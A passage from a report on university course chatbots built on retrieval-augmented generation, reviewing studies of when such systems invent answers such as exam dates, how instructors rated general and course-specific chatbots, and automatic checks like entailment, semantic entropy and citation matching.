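*Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation* (Rashtchian and Juan, 2025), Google's own account of the study, reports that Gemma gave wrong answers to 10.2% of questions without passages and to 66.1% with insufficient ones. The first percentage is for the whole set of questions, but the second is only for those whose passages were insufficient, and those questions may have been harder.

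A rough calculation shows that this can't explain the whole difference. Of the study's three question sets, the 66.1% fits only Musique, whose questions require combining several facts. In that set, 55.4% of the questions had insufficient passages. Even if all of Gemma's wrong answers without passages fell in this group, its error rate there would have been only 10.2/55.4, or about 18%. With insufficient passages it was 66%, more than three times as high. Unless the prompts differed in some other important way, the passages led Gemma to answer questions it would otherwise have refused.

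Mistral 7B shows a different pattern. The table compares its replies to the same questions with and without passages, only some of which were sufficient to answer them.

| Question set and condition | Correct | Refused | Wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Musique, no passages | 6.6% | 29.8% | 63.6% |
| Musique, with passages | 28.8% | 11.8% | 59.4% |
| HotpotQA, no passages | 32% | 7.6% | 60.4% |
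| HotpotQA, with passages | 46.6% | 9.2% | 44.2% |

Here, retrieval reduced wrong answers. Mistral was already guessing without passages, so there were many wrong guesses for the passages to correct and few refusals for them to disrupt. Gemma mostly refused without passages, so many more of its refusals could turn into wrong answers. Syllabot's model resembles Gemma in this respect, and a university that adds incomplete documents to such a model could get more invented answers than before.

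Models also gave wrong answers when people had confirmed that the passages were sufficient to answer the questions: Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 3.2% of them, GPT-4o on 12.7% and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 14.3%.

### Passages that almost answer the question

In other experiments, such as those in *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?*, irrelevant passages made models refuse more often, the opposite of Google's result. Both findings can be true if the effect depends on the kind of passage, and *CLADE* (Rayeed, Stewart and Ma, 2026) tested this directly.

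Three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters answered questions about which diseases certain drugs treat. Each question had five possible answers and the option "Not enough information to tell". The models answered every question first without a page and then with one. Pages about the right drug that mentioned neither the disease nor anything close to it raised refusals by 28.5 percentage points. Pages that named only the broader family of diseases, such as "pneumonia" when the answer was one particular kind, raised refusals by only 14.7 points, and about half of the extra answers given with these pages were wrong.

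To confirm the cause, the researchers took 130 pages that contained the answer and made two versions of each. One version left out every sentence that named the disease, and the other replaced the disease's name with the name of its family. The models refused 17.4 percentage points less often when the family name was there, so even a vague term could lead them to choose a specific answer.

The equivalent in a syllabus would be "The second midterm is in November" when a student asks for the day. A model given no mention of the exam may answer "I don't know", while one given "November" may answer with a specific date. The multiple-choice format probably exaggerates this effect, since it supplies specific answers. When Rayeed and colleagues removed the options, between 17.5% and 45% of the replies gave the family name instead, which is incomplete but true, like answering "in November".

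They also told the models to refuse if the page named only a broad category. This raised refusals by 15.2 points on the near misses, but also by 9.1 points on pages that contained the exact answer. The models became more cautious in general but not much better at recognizing near misses.

Search software looks for passages that resemble the question, so it tends to produce near misses. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) removed the passages that contained the answer and filled the prompt with others. The refusal rate reached 95% with random passages, but only 74% to 77% with passages retrieved by three common search methods.

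Better search can make a model more likely to invent an answer when the documents don't contain one. Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025), in *The Distracting Effect*, measured how likely a model is to answer from a passage that doesn't contain the answer, despite being instructed to abstain in that case. The higher the search software ranked such a passage, the more likely the model was to answer. Re-sorting the results with a second model made the top passages even more misleading. In the SyllabusQA test by Misrahi and colleagues, re-sorting was part of the setup that worked best, but nearly all of those questions had an answer somewhere in the collection. When asked for a date that no document contains, the same software would rank the most misleading passage first, perhaps the one with the date of the first midterm.

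Models are even less likely to abstain when a passage contains a complete but wrong answer. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (Setiawan, 2026) tested three small models that were told to abstain if the passages didn't contain enough information. When the answer was missing, the models answered at most 3% of the questions. When one of the five passages contained a planted wrong answer, they answered 41.6%, and 63% of those replies repeated the planted answer.

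The models had followed their instructions, because the passages contained enough information to answer, but that information was false. Last year's syllabus presents the same problem. An instruction such as "Say you don't know if the answer isn't in the documents" won't stop a model from giving an old date, because the date is in the documents. Removing old files from the collection, or writing the term and year into every passage, is more likely to help.

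### Current models when the search finds nothing

Most of these experiments used small or old models. *Search Engines Never Say No* (Chandradevan, Ghosh and Selvendran, 2026) included three recent Claude models: Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5. The models could search a large collection of Wikipedia passages from which the researchers had removed the answers. Normally the search tool returned the closest passages, as most such tools do. In other runs it returned a message that it had found no reliable results and that the collection might not contain the information.

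The table shows how often four of the models abstained, averaged over two sets of questions. Abstaining was the desired behavior in every case.

| What the model received | Qwen3-8B | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Claude Opus 5.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Irrelevant passages | 14% | 28% | 2% | 1% |
| The same, with a system prompt to answer "unknown" if there is no evidence | 19% | 36% | 14% | 21% |
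| A message that the search found nothing reliable | 94% | 57% | 3% | 4% |
| The same message, with advice to search again or answer "unknown" | 97% | 81% | 5% | 6% |

All of the models gave many wrong answers when the passages were irrelevant, and 65% of the wrong answers in the study copied something from a passage the model had just been given. A chatbot could similarly give the date of the first midterm when asked for the date of the second.

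For the small Qwen model and for Haiku, an honest message from the search tool that it had found nothing useful worked much better than a warning in the system prompt. A university that runs its own chatbot could add such a message without retraining the model, but the tool would have to detect failed searches. Chandradevan and colleagues tried several automatic detectors, and each missed many failed searches or rejected a large share of successful ones.

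The two strongest models hardly reacted to the message and answered from memory instead. On these questions that was often reasonable. When the tool reported no results, Opus 5.5 still gave the right answer to about 45% of the questions, because the facts were public and it had learned them. The system prompt did make it abstain more often, but it mostly gave up correct answers. On one of the two sets of questions, correct answers from memory fell from 41.6% to 22.2%, while wrong ones fell only from 52.9% to 50.6%. (The scoring is strict about wording, so the true error rates are probably lower.)

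If Opus 5.5 treated a private midterm date like a fact from Wikipedia, it would almost always answer and would nearly always be wrong. It may well behave differently, since it would have no memory of the date at all, and this experiment included few questions, if any, about things the model had no memory of. Testing this would require only a private syllabus and a search tool that returns no results.

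*Unlocking dependable responses with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform's Agentic RAG* (Rashtchian and Juan, 2026) describes another remedy that Google has tried. The system checks whether the passages it found are sufficient before it answers. If they aren't, it works out what is missing and searches for it. In a test with 824 questions, it answered 90.1% correctly even when it had to pick the right one of four document collections. This would help a student whose exam date is in a separate schedule that the first search missed, but the system still has to refuse if the lecturer hasn't set the date yet.

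## Instructors' ratings of general and course-specific chatbots

An instructor who knows the course can judge whether a reply would have helped the student, which word overlap can't measure. In several studies, instructors rated a general chatbot and one that had the course documents, scoring correctness and helpfulness separately. In the largest study, the general chatbot was usually correct but rarely helpful.

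### 340 questions from a web development course

*Specialist vs. Generalist Generative AI for Student Learning* (O'Dell and DeOrio, 2025) used forum questions from a University of Michigan web systems course that enrolls more than 400 students a semester. The students build a search engine, a distributed computing system and three versions of an Instagram clone. The researchers set aside 340 of the 2,878 usable questions for the test.

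The general chatbot was ChatGPT Pro, running GPT-4 without course material. The course chatbots also ran on GPT-4, but for each question they retrieved up to four documents from a collection of project specifications, tutorials, lectures, lab slides and the remaining 2,538 forum threads. One chatbot covered all five projects, and five others covered one each.

For each question, an instructor prompted ChatGPT, the course-wide chatbot and the chatbot for the relevant project, then rated the three replies. A reply counted as helpful if it would help a student make progress on the project and would be reasonable advice from course staff.

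The instructors rated 70% of ChatGPT's replies as correct but only 26% as helpful. The figures were 80% and 70% for the course-wide chatbot, and 77% and 70% for the single-project chatbots. The instructors also picked the best reply to each question, with ties allowed. They picked ChatGPT's only 9% of the time, compared with 56% and 59% for the course chatbots.

At least 44% of ChatGPT's 340 replies (about 150) were therefore correct but unhelpful, compared with at least 10% of the course-wide chatbot's.

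The course-wide chatbot was unreliable even with the documents. It answered 96% of the questions about the first project correctly, but only 65% of those about the search engine.

### True in general, useless for the assignment

One student asked whether the timestamps on their page should update in real time, update on reload, or not update at all. The course-wide chatbot replied that real-time updates weren't necessary and that the timestamps should update on reload. ChatGPT replied that it depended on the user experience the student wanted, and went through the options. It said, for example, that real-time updates suit chat applications and live events, while a fixed timestamp may be enough if it serves only as a historical reference.

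All of this is true of websites in general, but the student had already listed the three options and needed to know which one the assignment required. In their slides on the study, O'Dell and DeOrio describe ChatGPT's replies as generic and much longer than the course chatbots' replies.

Such a reply can count as correct because the instructors had to judge correctness "considering the student's prompt in isolation". The question about timestamps doesn't include the project specification, so a reply can ignore the specification and still be correct. The slides equate "correct" with "not a hallucination", so generic answers aren't counted as hallucinations. That is fair, but the 70% therefore doesn't measure how often ChatGPT's replies fit an assignment's requirements.

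The same rule could also lead instructors to miss some fabricated answers. Another student asked whether a program had to throw an error if the templates directory didn't exist. "Yes, it must" would be sensible programming advice, so an instructor who read the question in isolation might accept it even if the project had no such requirement.

Some of ChatGPT's replies counted as correct only because they were very long and listed many possible answers, including the right one. The Michigan instructors rated these replies as unhelpful because the extra information could mislead students. Long lists of guesses can raise fact recall on SyllabusQA in the same way.

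Instructors would probably rate an honest refusal, such as "I can't see your project specification", the same way as a generic answer: correct but unhelpful. O'Dell and DeOrio don't report how many replies were refusals, so the 44% can't be read as a count of generic answers, although their description suggests that most of them were. The 30% of replies that were incorrect can include ordinary programming mistakes as well as fabrications about the course.

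### ChatEd and the accuracy of a refusal

*ChatEd* (Wang, Ramos and Lawrence, 2024) describes a smaller comparison from 2023 at the University of British Columbia. The chatbot, also called ChatEd, retrieves passages from a course's slides, labs and syllabus and passes them to GPT-3.5. The instructor and teaching assistants of two database courses rated ChatEd's and ChatGPT's replies to 20 questions on a scale from 1 to 5. ChatGPT also ran GPT-3.5, but without the course documents. ChatEd averaged 5 for accuracy and 4.5 for helpfulness, while ChatGPT averaged 4.4 and 3.4.

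The researchers found ChatGPT weaker on course-specific content, and especially on deadlines, policies and administration. They give no separate scores for these topics, but they print five of the questions with both chatbots' replies. ChatGPT did well on the two that any database textbook could answer. The other three depended on the course:

| Question | ChatGPT's reply | Relevance | Accuracy | Helpfulness |
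| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "When are the midterm exams?" | Has no access to the schedule; suggests checking the syllabus | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| "What are the major components of this course?" | Asks which course the student means | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| "Are 'chunk' and 'block' interchangeable terms?" | Sometimes, depending on the field | 1 | 1 | 1 |

ChatEd gave the midterm dates as October 10 and November 2, cited the syllabus, and scored 5 on all three measures. ChatGPT refused to give dates, in a reply of about 200 words, but invented nothing. If its other replies about deadlines were similar, they were unhelpful but didn't contain made-up dates.

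The refusal got full marks for accuracy because the rubric for that score includes acknowledging the limits of one's knowledge. By that standard, the second reply should also have scored well, since ChatGPT couldn't know which course the student meant and said so. If that reply had received a 5 for accuracy, ChatGPT's average would have risen from 4.4 to 4.6.

The third reply is generic. It discusses what the two words mean in several fields, including cognitive science, when the student needed to know how a database course uses them. The raters in British Columbia gave it the lowest accuracy score, but under the Michigan rule it might have counted as correct.

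ChatGPT's average accuracy rating of 4.4 means that it lost 12 points over the 20 questions, eight of them on the request for clarification and the generic answer. Because most of the lost points came from replies that didn't give a specific answer, the score is a poor guide to how often ChatGPT hallucinated.

Other parts of the rubric favor ChatEd by design. Helpfulness includes citing sources, and accuracy includes using only information from the documents provided. ChatGPT had no documents, so it could do neither.

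### The gap depends on the questions and definitions

Other studies have found a much smaller gap between correctness and helpfulness, or a gap in the opposite direction. In *CourseAssist* (Feng, Liu and Ghosal, 2024), one instructor scored replies to 50 questions from a programming languages course and gave GPT-4 without course material a higher score for usefulness than for accuracy. Two of the three researchers work for the company that makes CourseAssist, the course-specific chatbot that GPT-4 was compared with.

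The choice of questions may explain this result. All 50 were about homework or concepts from the lectures, and the researchers had rewritten them to be clearer and more concise. Answering a clear question about a concept requires less information about the course than answering one about an assignment's requirements. A reply with a mistake can also be useful if it points the student in the right direction.

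*Multi-sourced AI Tutor for Non-Native English Speaker Students* (Shen, Ai and colleagues, 2026) summarizes a study by Hicke and colleagues (2023) that used forum questions from an introductory programming course. GPT-4's accuracy was only 0.40 before the researchers added retrieval. They counted a reply as accurate only if it was grounded as well as factually correct, which probably made it harder for a generic answer to pass.

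| Study | Accuracy without documents | Helpfulness without | Accuracy with documents | Helpfulness with |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| O'Dell and DeOrio (course-wide chatbot) | 70% | 26% | 80% | 70% |
| Wang, Ramos and Lawrence (scale of 1 to 5) | 4.4 | 3.4 | 5 | 4.5 |
| Feng and colleagues (scale of 0 to 1) | 0.71 | 0.83 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| Hicke and colleagues (scale of 0 to 1) | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.73 | 0.65 |

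In all four studies, the chatbot with documents scored higher on both measures. But the general chatbots' accuracy scores are not comparable across studies, because a generic answer can count as accurate under one study's definition but not another's.

### What else differed between the chatbots

In the Michigan experiment, the course chatbots differed from ChatGPT in their prompts as well as their access to documents. Their prompts described the projects and told the model to act as a helpful teaching assistant, admit when it didn't know the answer, and keep its replies as short as possible. ChatGPT got only the student's question, so it often had to infer that the question was about a university assignment.

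Some of the difference in helpfulness may come from length, since the instructors preferred concise replies. Giving GPT-4 the same project descriptions and instructions but no documents would help separate these effects.

*Quantitative Evaluation of Using Large Language Models and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Wang and Lawrence, 2025), a follow-up by two of ChatEd's designers, tested the effect of such instructions on Llama 3 70B. One prompt told the model to admit when it didn't know the answer, flag uncertainty and use only the course documents. The other let it use the documents as it saw fit. Correctness, scored by another language model, was 0.50 with the strict prompt and 0.46 with the looser one. Both prompts asked for concise replies, so the test doesn't measure the effect of brevity.

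Including answers to similar questions in the documents made a larger difference, raising correctness to 0.66 with the strict prompt and 0.64 with the looser one. The Michigan chatbots had this advantage too, since most of their replies drew on at least one old forum thread from the same pool as the test questions. A chatbot with only a syllabus and the project specifications might have been less helpful.

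Wang and Lawrence also found that documents matter most for questions that need course context. The models, which included GPT-4o, averaged 0.32 for correctness on these questions without documents and scored between 0.47 and 0.56 with them. On general computer science questions, they scored between 0.48 and 0.54 without documents.

The raters' expectations may also have influenced the ratings. Neither the Michigan paper nor the ChatEd paper mentions blind rating or reports how well the raters agreed. At Michigan, the instructor who typed each question into the three chatbots also rated the replies, so they knew which chatbot had written each one. Two people who contributed to the ratings had also co-written a paper on the group's earlier course chatbot. A preference for the course chatbots is unlikely to explain the 44-point difference in helpfulness, but it could explain much of the 10-point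 difference in correctness. Even a small study can use blind rating, as the one with program directors at DHBW Heidenheim did.

### Questions about requirements and dates

The Michigan questions are more about programming projects than dates. General advice can partly help a student with a programming problem but can't tell them when an exam is, so a general chatbot without documents might be helpful on fewer than 26% of questions about dates.

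Shen and colleagues report separate ratings for logistics questions, but only for a tutor that had the course documents. They tested it on 91 forum posts from a data science course at the University of Wisconsin-Madison. They posted the paper in October 2026, but the tutor runs on GPT-4, an older model. Their logistics category is broader than the one in this report because it includes questions about acceptable code and the required format of plots as well as the syllabus.

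Of the 21 logistics posts, the tutor answered 17 correctly (81%) and 13 helpfully (62%). In each of the other three categories, at least 97% of replies were correct and at least 88% were helpful. The logistics errors often occurred when the retrieved passages gave no clear guidance on a specific requirement and the model made an assumption instead of saying that the information was missing. The search found no helpful passage for four of the 21 posts. The tutor also answered four posts incorrectly, but the paper doesn't say whether they were the same four.

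Two of the researchers rated each reply, and the course instructor settled disagreements. The two raters' initial agreement was 0.94 for correctness and 0.85 for helpfulness, where 1 is perfect. This suggests that helpfulness is somewhat more subjective, so a study with one rater per reply needs a large difference in ratings to be convincing.

In *AI Meets Mathematics Education*, Barghorn, Sotnikova and colleagues (2026) removed questions about lecture logistics from their calculus data as "low-content" before they trained and tested a course model at EPFL, a Swiss university. Five instructors judged whether each of the model's replies was correct and, separately, whether it matched what the student wanted, such as a hint, an explanation or a check of their work. The same rating form would suit logistics questions well, because an instructor could mark general advice about midterms as correct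 but misaligned with a request for a date.

### Newer models and blind ratings

No published study appears to report instructors' ratings of the leading chatbots of late 2026 on course-specific questions, with and without the course documents. The best recent comparison uses questions that don't depend on a particular course. In Salinas, Frieders and colleagues (2026), *Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers*, 16 professors of contract law made 2,918 blind comparisons between answers to 40 questions typical of office hours. The answers came from the professors themselves, from Gemini 2.5 Pro, and from NotebookLM, a Google tool that answers from supplied documents and had the casebook all the professors use.

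The professors preferred the models' answers to their colleagues' about 75% of the time. They flagged 3.5% of the models' answers as harmful to learning, compared with 12% of their colleagues'. Having the casebook gave NotebookLM no clear advantage. On questions that the casebook answers, the professors preferred NotebookLM's answer to Gemini's in only 42% of comparisons, although Gemini had no documents. They also tended to prefer longer answers, whereas the Michigan instructors preferred short ones.

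The choice of questions probably explains much of the contrast with Michigan. Salinas and colleagues excluded references to particular lectures and slides from the answers so that professors from 14 law schools could judge them.

The human ratings date from August 2025. To cover newer models, the researchers used a language model as the judge, after checking its choices against the professors'. It ranked Claude Opus 4.7 first and placed every model above the professors' average. This is good evidence that newer general chatbots can explain a subject well, but the researchers didn't ask them for course dates or rules they had no way of knowing.

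Extra course material can even lower ratings when the question doesn't depend on it. In *Bringing Pedagogy into Focus* (2025), experts rated Llama-3-70B's replies to forum posts, written with and without related posts from the forum. With the related posts, scores for disciplinary understanding fell on about 60% of replies. The model tended to link similar posts instead of engaging closely with the one it was answering.

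## Automatic checks for unsupported answers

Instructors can't rate every reply before a student reads it, but software can check each one in seconds. It can compare the reply with the retrieved text, ask the model the same question again, or look up the sources the reply cites. Each of these checks catches some invented exam dates but can miss a date copied from last year's syllabus.

### How Jill Watson checks its answers

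A text entails a statement if the statement must be true whenever the text is. "The second midterm is on November 12" entails "There is a midterm in November", but not "The second midterm is at 10 a.m." Georgia Tech's teaching assistant applies this test to its own answers. As *Jill Watson* explains, it handles a question about a course in six steps:

1. GPT-3.5 rewrites the question so that it makes sense on its own. "When is it due?" becomes "When is Assignment 2 due?" if the student has just mentioned that assignment.
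2. The software ranks the course passages by their similarity to the question and keeps the top 20, in four batches of five.
3. GPT-3.5 receives the first batch, the earlier messages and the current date, with the instruction to answer from the passages or admit that it doesn't know.
4. A second prompt asks GPT-3.5 to classify the reply. A reply counts as a refusal if it declines for lack of information or refers the student to the staff. After a refusal, the software tries the next batch.
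5. Once a batch produces an answer, a third prompt asks whether the five passages entail it. If they do, the student simply gets the answer. If they don't, the student gets the same answer with a warning that confidence is low and advice to check it.
6. If all four batches lead to refusals, the student gets a refusal.

Trying several batches prevents some needless refusals, since the exam date, for example, may be in the seventh passage. But it also gives the model four chances to answer a question when no document contains the answer. If the model wrongly answers from 5% of such batches, independently each time, it will answer about 19% of these questions by the fourth batch. Syllabot refused less often with more passages, which points to the same risk.

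The refusal classifier can also discard a correct answer or accept one that doesn't answer the question. It might discard "The second midterm is on November 12. Email the teaching assistant if you have a conflict" because the answer refers the student to the staff. It accepts "Second midterms usually fall in November" because that isn't a refusal, and the search ends even if the next batch contains the date. The entailment check should add a warning to this generic answer, but it doesn't restart the search.

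The first version that students used had neither the warning nor page citations. When a student asked it about the course's RPM project, it expanded the abbreviation as "Resource Planning and Management". After the student objected, it gave the correct expansion, Raven's Progressive Matrices, a visual reasoning test. An entailment check could have flagged the first expansion because it was presumably not in the course documents.

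### The test on 150 questions

Four students used an AI course's syllabus, e-book and video transcripts to write 150 questions, some of them deliberately unanswerable. Human graders then marked the replies of Jill Watson and of OpenAI's Assistants service, a tool for building chatbots that answer from uploaded files. Both systems had these documents and ran the November 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo.

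Jill Watson passed on 76.7% of the questions and the Assistants service on 31.3%. An older Jill Watson, which selected answers from a database instead of generating them, passed on 26.0%. The graders also marked failures as harmful if they could mislead students to their detriment. The paper gives harmful replies as a share of failures, but a student needs to know how common they are among all replies:

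| System | Passed | Failed | Harmful | Harmful, share of failures | Harmful, share of all replies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Jill Watson | 115 | 35 | 2 | 5.7% | 1.3% |
| OpenAI Assistants | 47 | 103 | 17 | 16.5% | 11.3% |

The Assistants service's failures appear about three times as likely to be harmful as Jill Watson's. Because the service also failed much more often, its replies overall were more than eight times as likely to be harmful. Jill Watson gave only two harmful replies, so its true rate could be anywhere from about 0.2% to 5%.

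Georgia Tech gives slightly different figures on its website, where 78.7% and 30.7% of replies passed, and 2.7% and 14.4% of the failures were harmful. Harmful replies would then be about 0.6% and 10% of the total, which supports the same conclusion.

The entailment check probably contributed little to this result. It adds a warning but leaves the answer unchanged, so it can't turn a failure into a pass. The two systems also differed in how they searched the documents and in their prompts. The researchers blame poor retrieval for 20 of Jill Watson's 35 failures and 70 of the Assistants service's 103. They also suspect that OpenAI's prompt discouraged refusals. To measure the check itself, they would need to report how many wrong and how many correct answers it flagged.

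Answers about course logistics may need such checks more than answers about textbook content. Goel (2024) reports in *The Return of Jill Watson* that, in other tests before deployment, the assistant correctly answered 75% to 80% of questions about syllabuses and similar sources, but typically more than 90% of questions about textbooks.

### Wrong answers that pass an entailment check

An entailment check tests only whether the retrieved passages support the answer, so it can pass an answer that is false. If the software retrieves the 2025 syllabus, and that syllabus lists the second midterm on November 13, the check does not flag "The second midterm is on November 13", even if the student is asking about a later year.

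Automatic checks can also miss changes to qualified statements. Suppose a syllabus states that the instructor "may drop the lowest quiz score", and the chatbot tells a student that the lowest score "will be dropped". A strict reader would reject this answer, but a checking model may accept it because nearly all the words match.

CourseChat, a tutor for business courses at the University of Lethbridge in Canada, made a similar error. *On-Premises Multi-Course RAG Tutoring for Business Education* (Shapiro and Lindemann, 2026) describes the tutor, which runs on Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from 2024. Shapiro and Lindemann tried an entailment classifier on two errors that the tutor had made in use. The classifier missed both, although it caught simplified versions of some errors. It checked whether the passage contradicted the answer, which is a weaker test than Jill Watson's. A check for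 contradictions alone would let through an invented exam date that the passage never mentions, because the passage neither entails nor contradicts it.

The stricter test raises more false alarms because it can flag good advice, such as "Ask your instructor", that the syllabus may not entail. CourseChat's classifier labeled a made-up teaching example neutral, and Shapiro and Lindemann point out that a rule against everything the text doesn't entail would block legitimate explanations.

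Statements that something doesn't exist are especially hard to check. When asked what was due in a certain week, Jill Watson named one survey and said no other assignments were due. Five passages can entail the survey's due date, but they entail that nothing else was due only if they include the whole schedule for that week.

### Asking ten times

Asking a chatbot the same question several times is a check that doesn't require any course documents. If the model has no basis for a date, it may give a different one each time. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen et al., 2024) presents a measure based on this idea.

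They sample ten replies to the same question, with the model's usual randomness switched on. Software then groups the replies by meaning, putting two in the same group if each entails the other, so "It's on November 12" and "November 12" count as one answer. If p is the share of replies in a group, then

Semantic entropy = −Σ p ln p

where the sum runs over all the groups. This is the "discrete" version, which needs only the text of the replies. The standard version also uses the probabilities that the model gives to them, which many chatbots don't reveal. The two perform about equally well.

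Suppose a chatbot without documents names November 12 four times, November 10 three times, November 17 twice and November 5 once. The entropy is

−(0.4 ln 0.4 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 1.28 nats

A nat is the unit of entropy calculated with natural logarithms. Ten identical replies would have an entropy of 0 nats, and ten different replies would have an entropy of 2.30. The table compares this case with four others in which the true date is November 12.

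| Ten replies | Semantic entropy | Should the check flag them? | Does it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Four dates in proportions 4, 3, 2 and 1 | 1.28 | Yes | Yes |
| "November 13", ten times, from the 2025 syllabus | 0 | Yes | No |
| "November 12", ten times, from the 2026 syllabus | 0 | No | No |
| "I can't see your syllabus", ten times | 0 | No | No |
| "November 12" five times, "November 12 at 10 a.m." five times | 0.69 | No | Perhaps |

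In the first row, the most common answer is correct by luck, but the entropy shows that the model was guessing.

The last row is a false alarm, and Farquhar and colleagues found a similar one. When asked when a television service was launched, a model sometimes replied "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998". The full date entails the year, but the year alone doesn't entail the full date, so the software put the two replies in separate groups and treated the model as uncertain. For questions about an exam date, extracting the day from each reply and comparing only that would be better.

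Across 30 combinations of models and question sets, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.790, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. This means that a randomly chosen wrong answer had higher entropy than a randomly chosen right one about four times in five. Three other methods scored between 0.687 and 0.698. The models were open ones from 2023, such as Llama 2 and Mistral 7B, and they answered without being given documents.

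Asking a question repeatedly also costs money. *Tailoring Chatbots for Higher Education* (Kortemeyer, 2024) reports that running the model behind a course chatbot at ETH Zurich cost $7.50 per student per course each semester. Ten extra replies to every question could have added as much as $75, although models have since become much cheaper.

### When all ten replies are wrong

Farquhar and colleagues state that their method doesn't help when a model is consistently wrong, and later studies suggest this is common. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (Li, Dai and Li, 2026) found that Llama 3 8B produced the same output all ten times for about 12% of its hallucinations on one set of questions. *Semantic Energy* (2025) reports that in some datasets, nearly half of the answers that kept the same meaning every time were wrong.

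In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) distinguished between errors that vary across attempts and errors that stay the same. For Llama 3.1 8B on science questions, semantic entropy scored 0.88 at detecting the varying errors but 0.46, slightly worse than chance, at detecting the consistent ones. Larger models made fewer varying errors but about as many consistent ones, or slightly more. Asking the same question repeatedly may therefore catch a smaller share of errors as models improve.

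Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analyzed 265,000 replies to hard science and mathematics questions. When at least 80% of GPT-4.1's replies to a multiple-choice science question agreed, the majority answer was wrong 48% of the time. For the smaller GPT-4.1 mini, the figure was 36%. Both are OpenAI models from 2025. A smaller check on three newer Claude models, including Opus 4.7, also found high agreement on wrong answers.

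Reasoning at length can make the repetition worse. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested two Qwen3 models with their reasoning mode on and off, so that nothing else about the model changed. The measure was the chance that two wrong answers to the same question match. In the exam example, if the true date were November 19, all ten replies would be wrong and the chance would be

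(4 × 3 + 3 × 2 + 2 × 1 + 1 × 0)/(10 × 9) = 0.22

With reasoning on, this chance rose in all ten comparisons. On multiple-choice science questions, it rose from 0.65 to 0.77 for the smaller model. Reasoning also made the models wrong much less often, which roughly canceled the harm to majority voting. But reasoning can't supply an exam date that the model has never seen, so in that case it might harm majority voting without making the model wrong less often.

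None of these studies used course questions, but they suggest where repeated asking should work. A chatbot without course documents is likely to give different exam dates each time, because many dates are plausible, just as DeepSeek-V3 gave three different birthdays for Adam Kalai. A course's credits have an obvious default, so a model may reply "three" every time even if it has no information about the course. When a chatbot has documents, its errors often come from the text and repeat each time the model processes it. Repeated asking is therefore better suited to a general chatbot with no syllabus than to the course chatbot that a university is more likely to be testing.

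### Asking a second model

A university could also ask a different model the same question. Tan and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions that Qwen2.5 14B consistently got wrong. *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) finds that repeated asking detects errors better when combined with a check for disagreement between models, but warns that models with similar training data may make the same mistakes. Ding found that GPT models and the two smaller Claude models chose the same wrong options more often than they would by chance.

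Checking the answer with a second model wouldn't reveal that the syllabus is out of date. If both models receive the 2025 schedule, both will probably answer "November 13", and their agreement will look like confirmation.

Repeated asking is even less reliable for long replies, because once a model has written a false statement, it builds on it. In *Reliability Scales Inversely*, Chakrabarti (2026) found that in four small Qwen3 models, semantic entropy was 28% to 34% lower on fabrications that immediately followed another than on the first. If a model invents an exam date, then a room and a list of chapters, the check may flag only the date. Asking the model about each claim separately, without the earlier text, is safer. Farquhar and colleagues do this for biographies written by GPT-4. They split each biography into single claims, write questions that each claim would answer, and sample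 new answers.

### Citations and quotations

A citation lets the student look up the exam date, but it helps only if the page exists and gives the right date. Software can easily check whether the cited page exists and whether the quoted words are on it. Deciding whether those words support the answer requires another entailment check or a person.

In Shapiro and Lindemann's audit of ten requests to CourseChat, every citation led to a real source, but only three replies were fully supported. One was partially supported, and two contradicted their source. In the other four cases, the search missed evidence that was in the collection. The researchers chose these requests to diagnose problems, so the proportions don't show how often students get such replies.

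The next test used a larger model, Qwen3.6 35B, which had to list its sources with word-for-word quotations before answering. Software rejected any answer whose quotations didn't match the source text. Nine of 12 answers passed, but one of those nine was seriously wrong because it turned a qualified benefit of holding cash into a guarantee. The software withheld the other three answers. Two did lack evidence, but the third was to an answerable question.

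Dates are easier to check than explanations of finance. A program can extract "November 12" from the reply and search for it in the cited passage. This would catch an invented date such as November 17, but if the passage lists both midterms, it would miss an answer that gives the first midterm's date for the second. The program should also check the term and year of the cited document, because a date quoted correctly from last year's syllabus would pass the search.

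Semantic entropy is a poor substitute for looking up the source. Higher entropy usually suggests that an answer is invented, but *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026) reports that this relationship reverses for questions about citations, so an invented citation can have lower entropy than a correct one.

### A test for one course

Checks can fail in ways their designers don't expect, so a university should test the whole chatbot before students use it. A hundred questions are enough for a first test.

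Course staff could write 60 answerable questions, noting the answer and page for each, and 40 unanswerable ones that look just as ordinary, such as the date of a third midterm in a course with two, or the room for an exam that has no room yet. Some answerable questions should have a different answer in last year's syllabus, to show whether the chatbot is using old documents. A person who doesn't know which version of the chatbot wrote the replies should sort them into correct, fabricated, generic and refused. Fact-QA can't replace this sorting because it gives an invented date and an honest refusal the same score.

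The following hypothetical counts describe one chatbot tested with each of two system prompts. Only one prompt tells it to reply "I don't know" when the documents don't contain the answer. For simplicity, we assume that none of its wrong answers had any basis in the documents.

| Question and reply | Without the instruction | With the instruction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Answerable (60): correct | 53 | 32 |
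| Answerable: fabricated | 5 | 2 |
| Answerable: generic | 1 | 3 |
| Answerable: refused | 1 | 23 |
| Unanswerable (40): refused | 17 | 38 |
| Unanswerable: fabricated | 21 | 1 |
| Unanswerable: generic | 2 | 1 |

Three figures summarize the results:

- Overall accuracy is the number of correct answers plus refusals of unanswerable questions, divided by all questions. It is (53 + 17)/100 = 70% without the instruction and (32 + 38)/100 = 70% with it.
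- The fabrication rate is the number of fabricated answers divided by all questions. It is (5 + 21)/100 = 26% without the instruction and (2 + 1)/100 = 3% with it.
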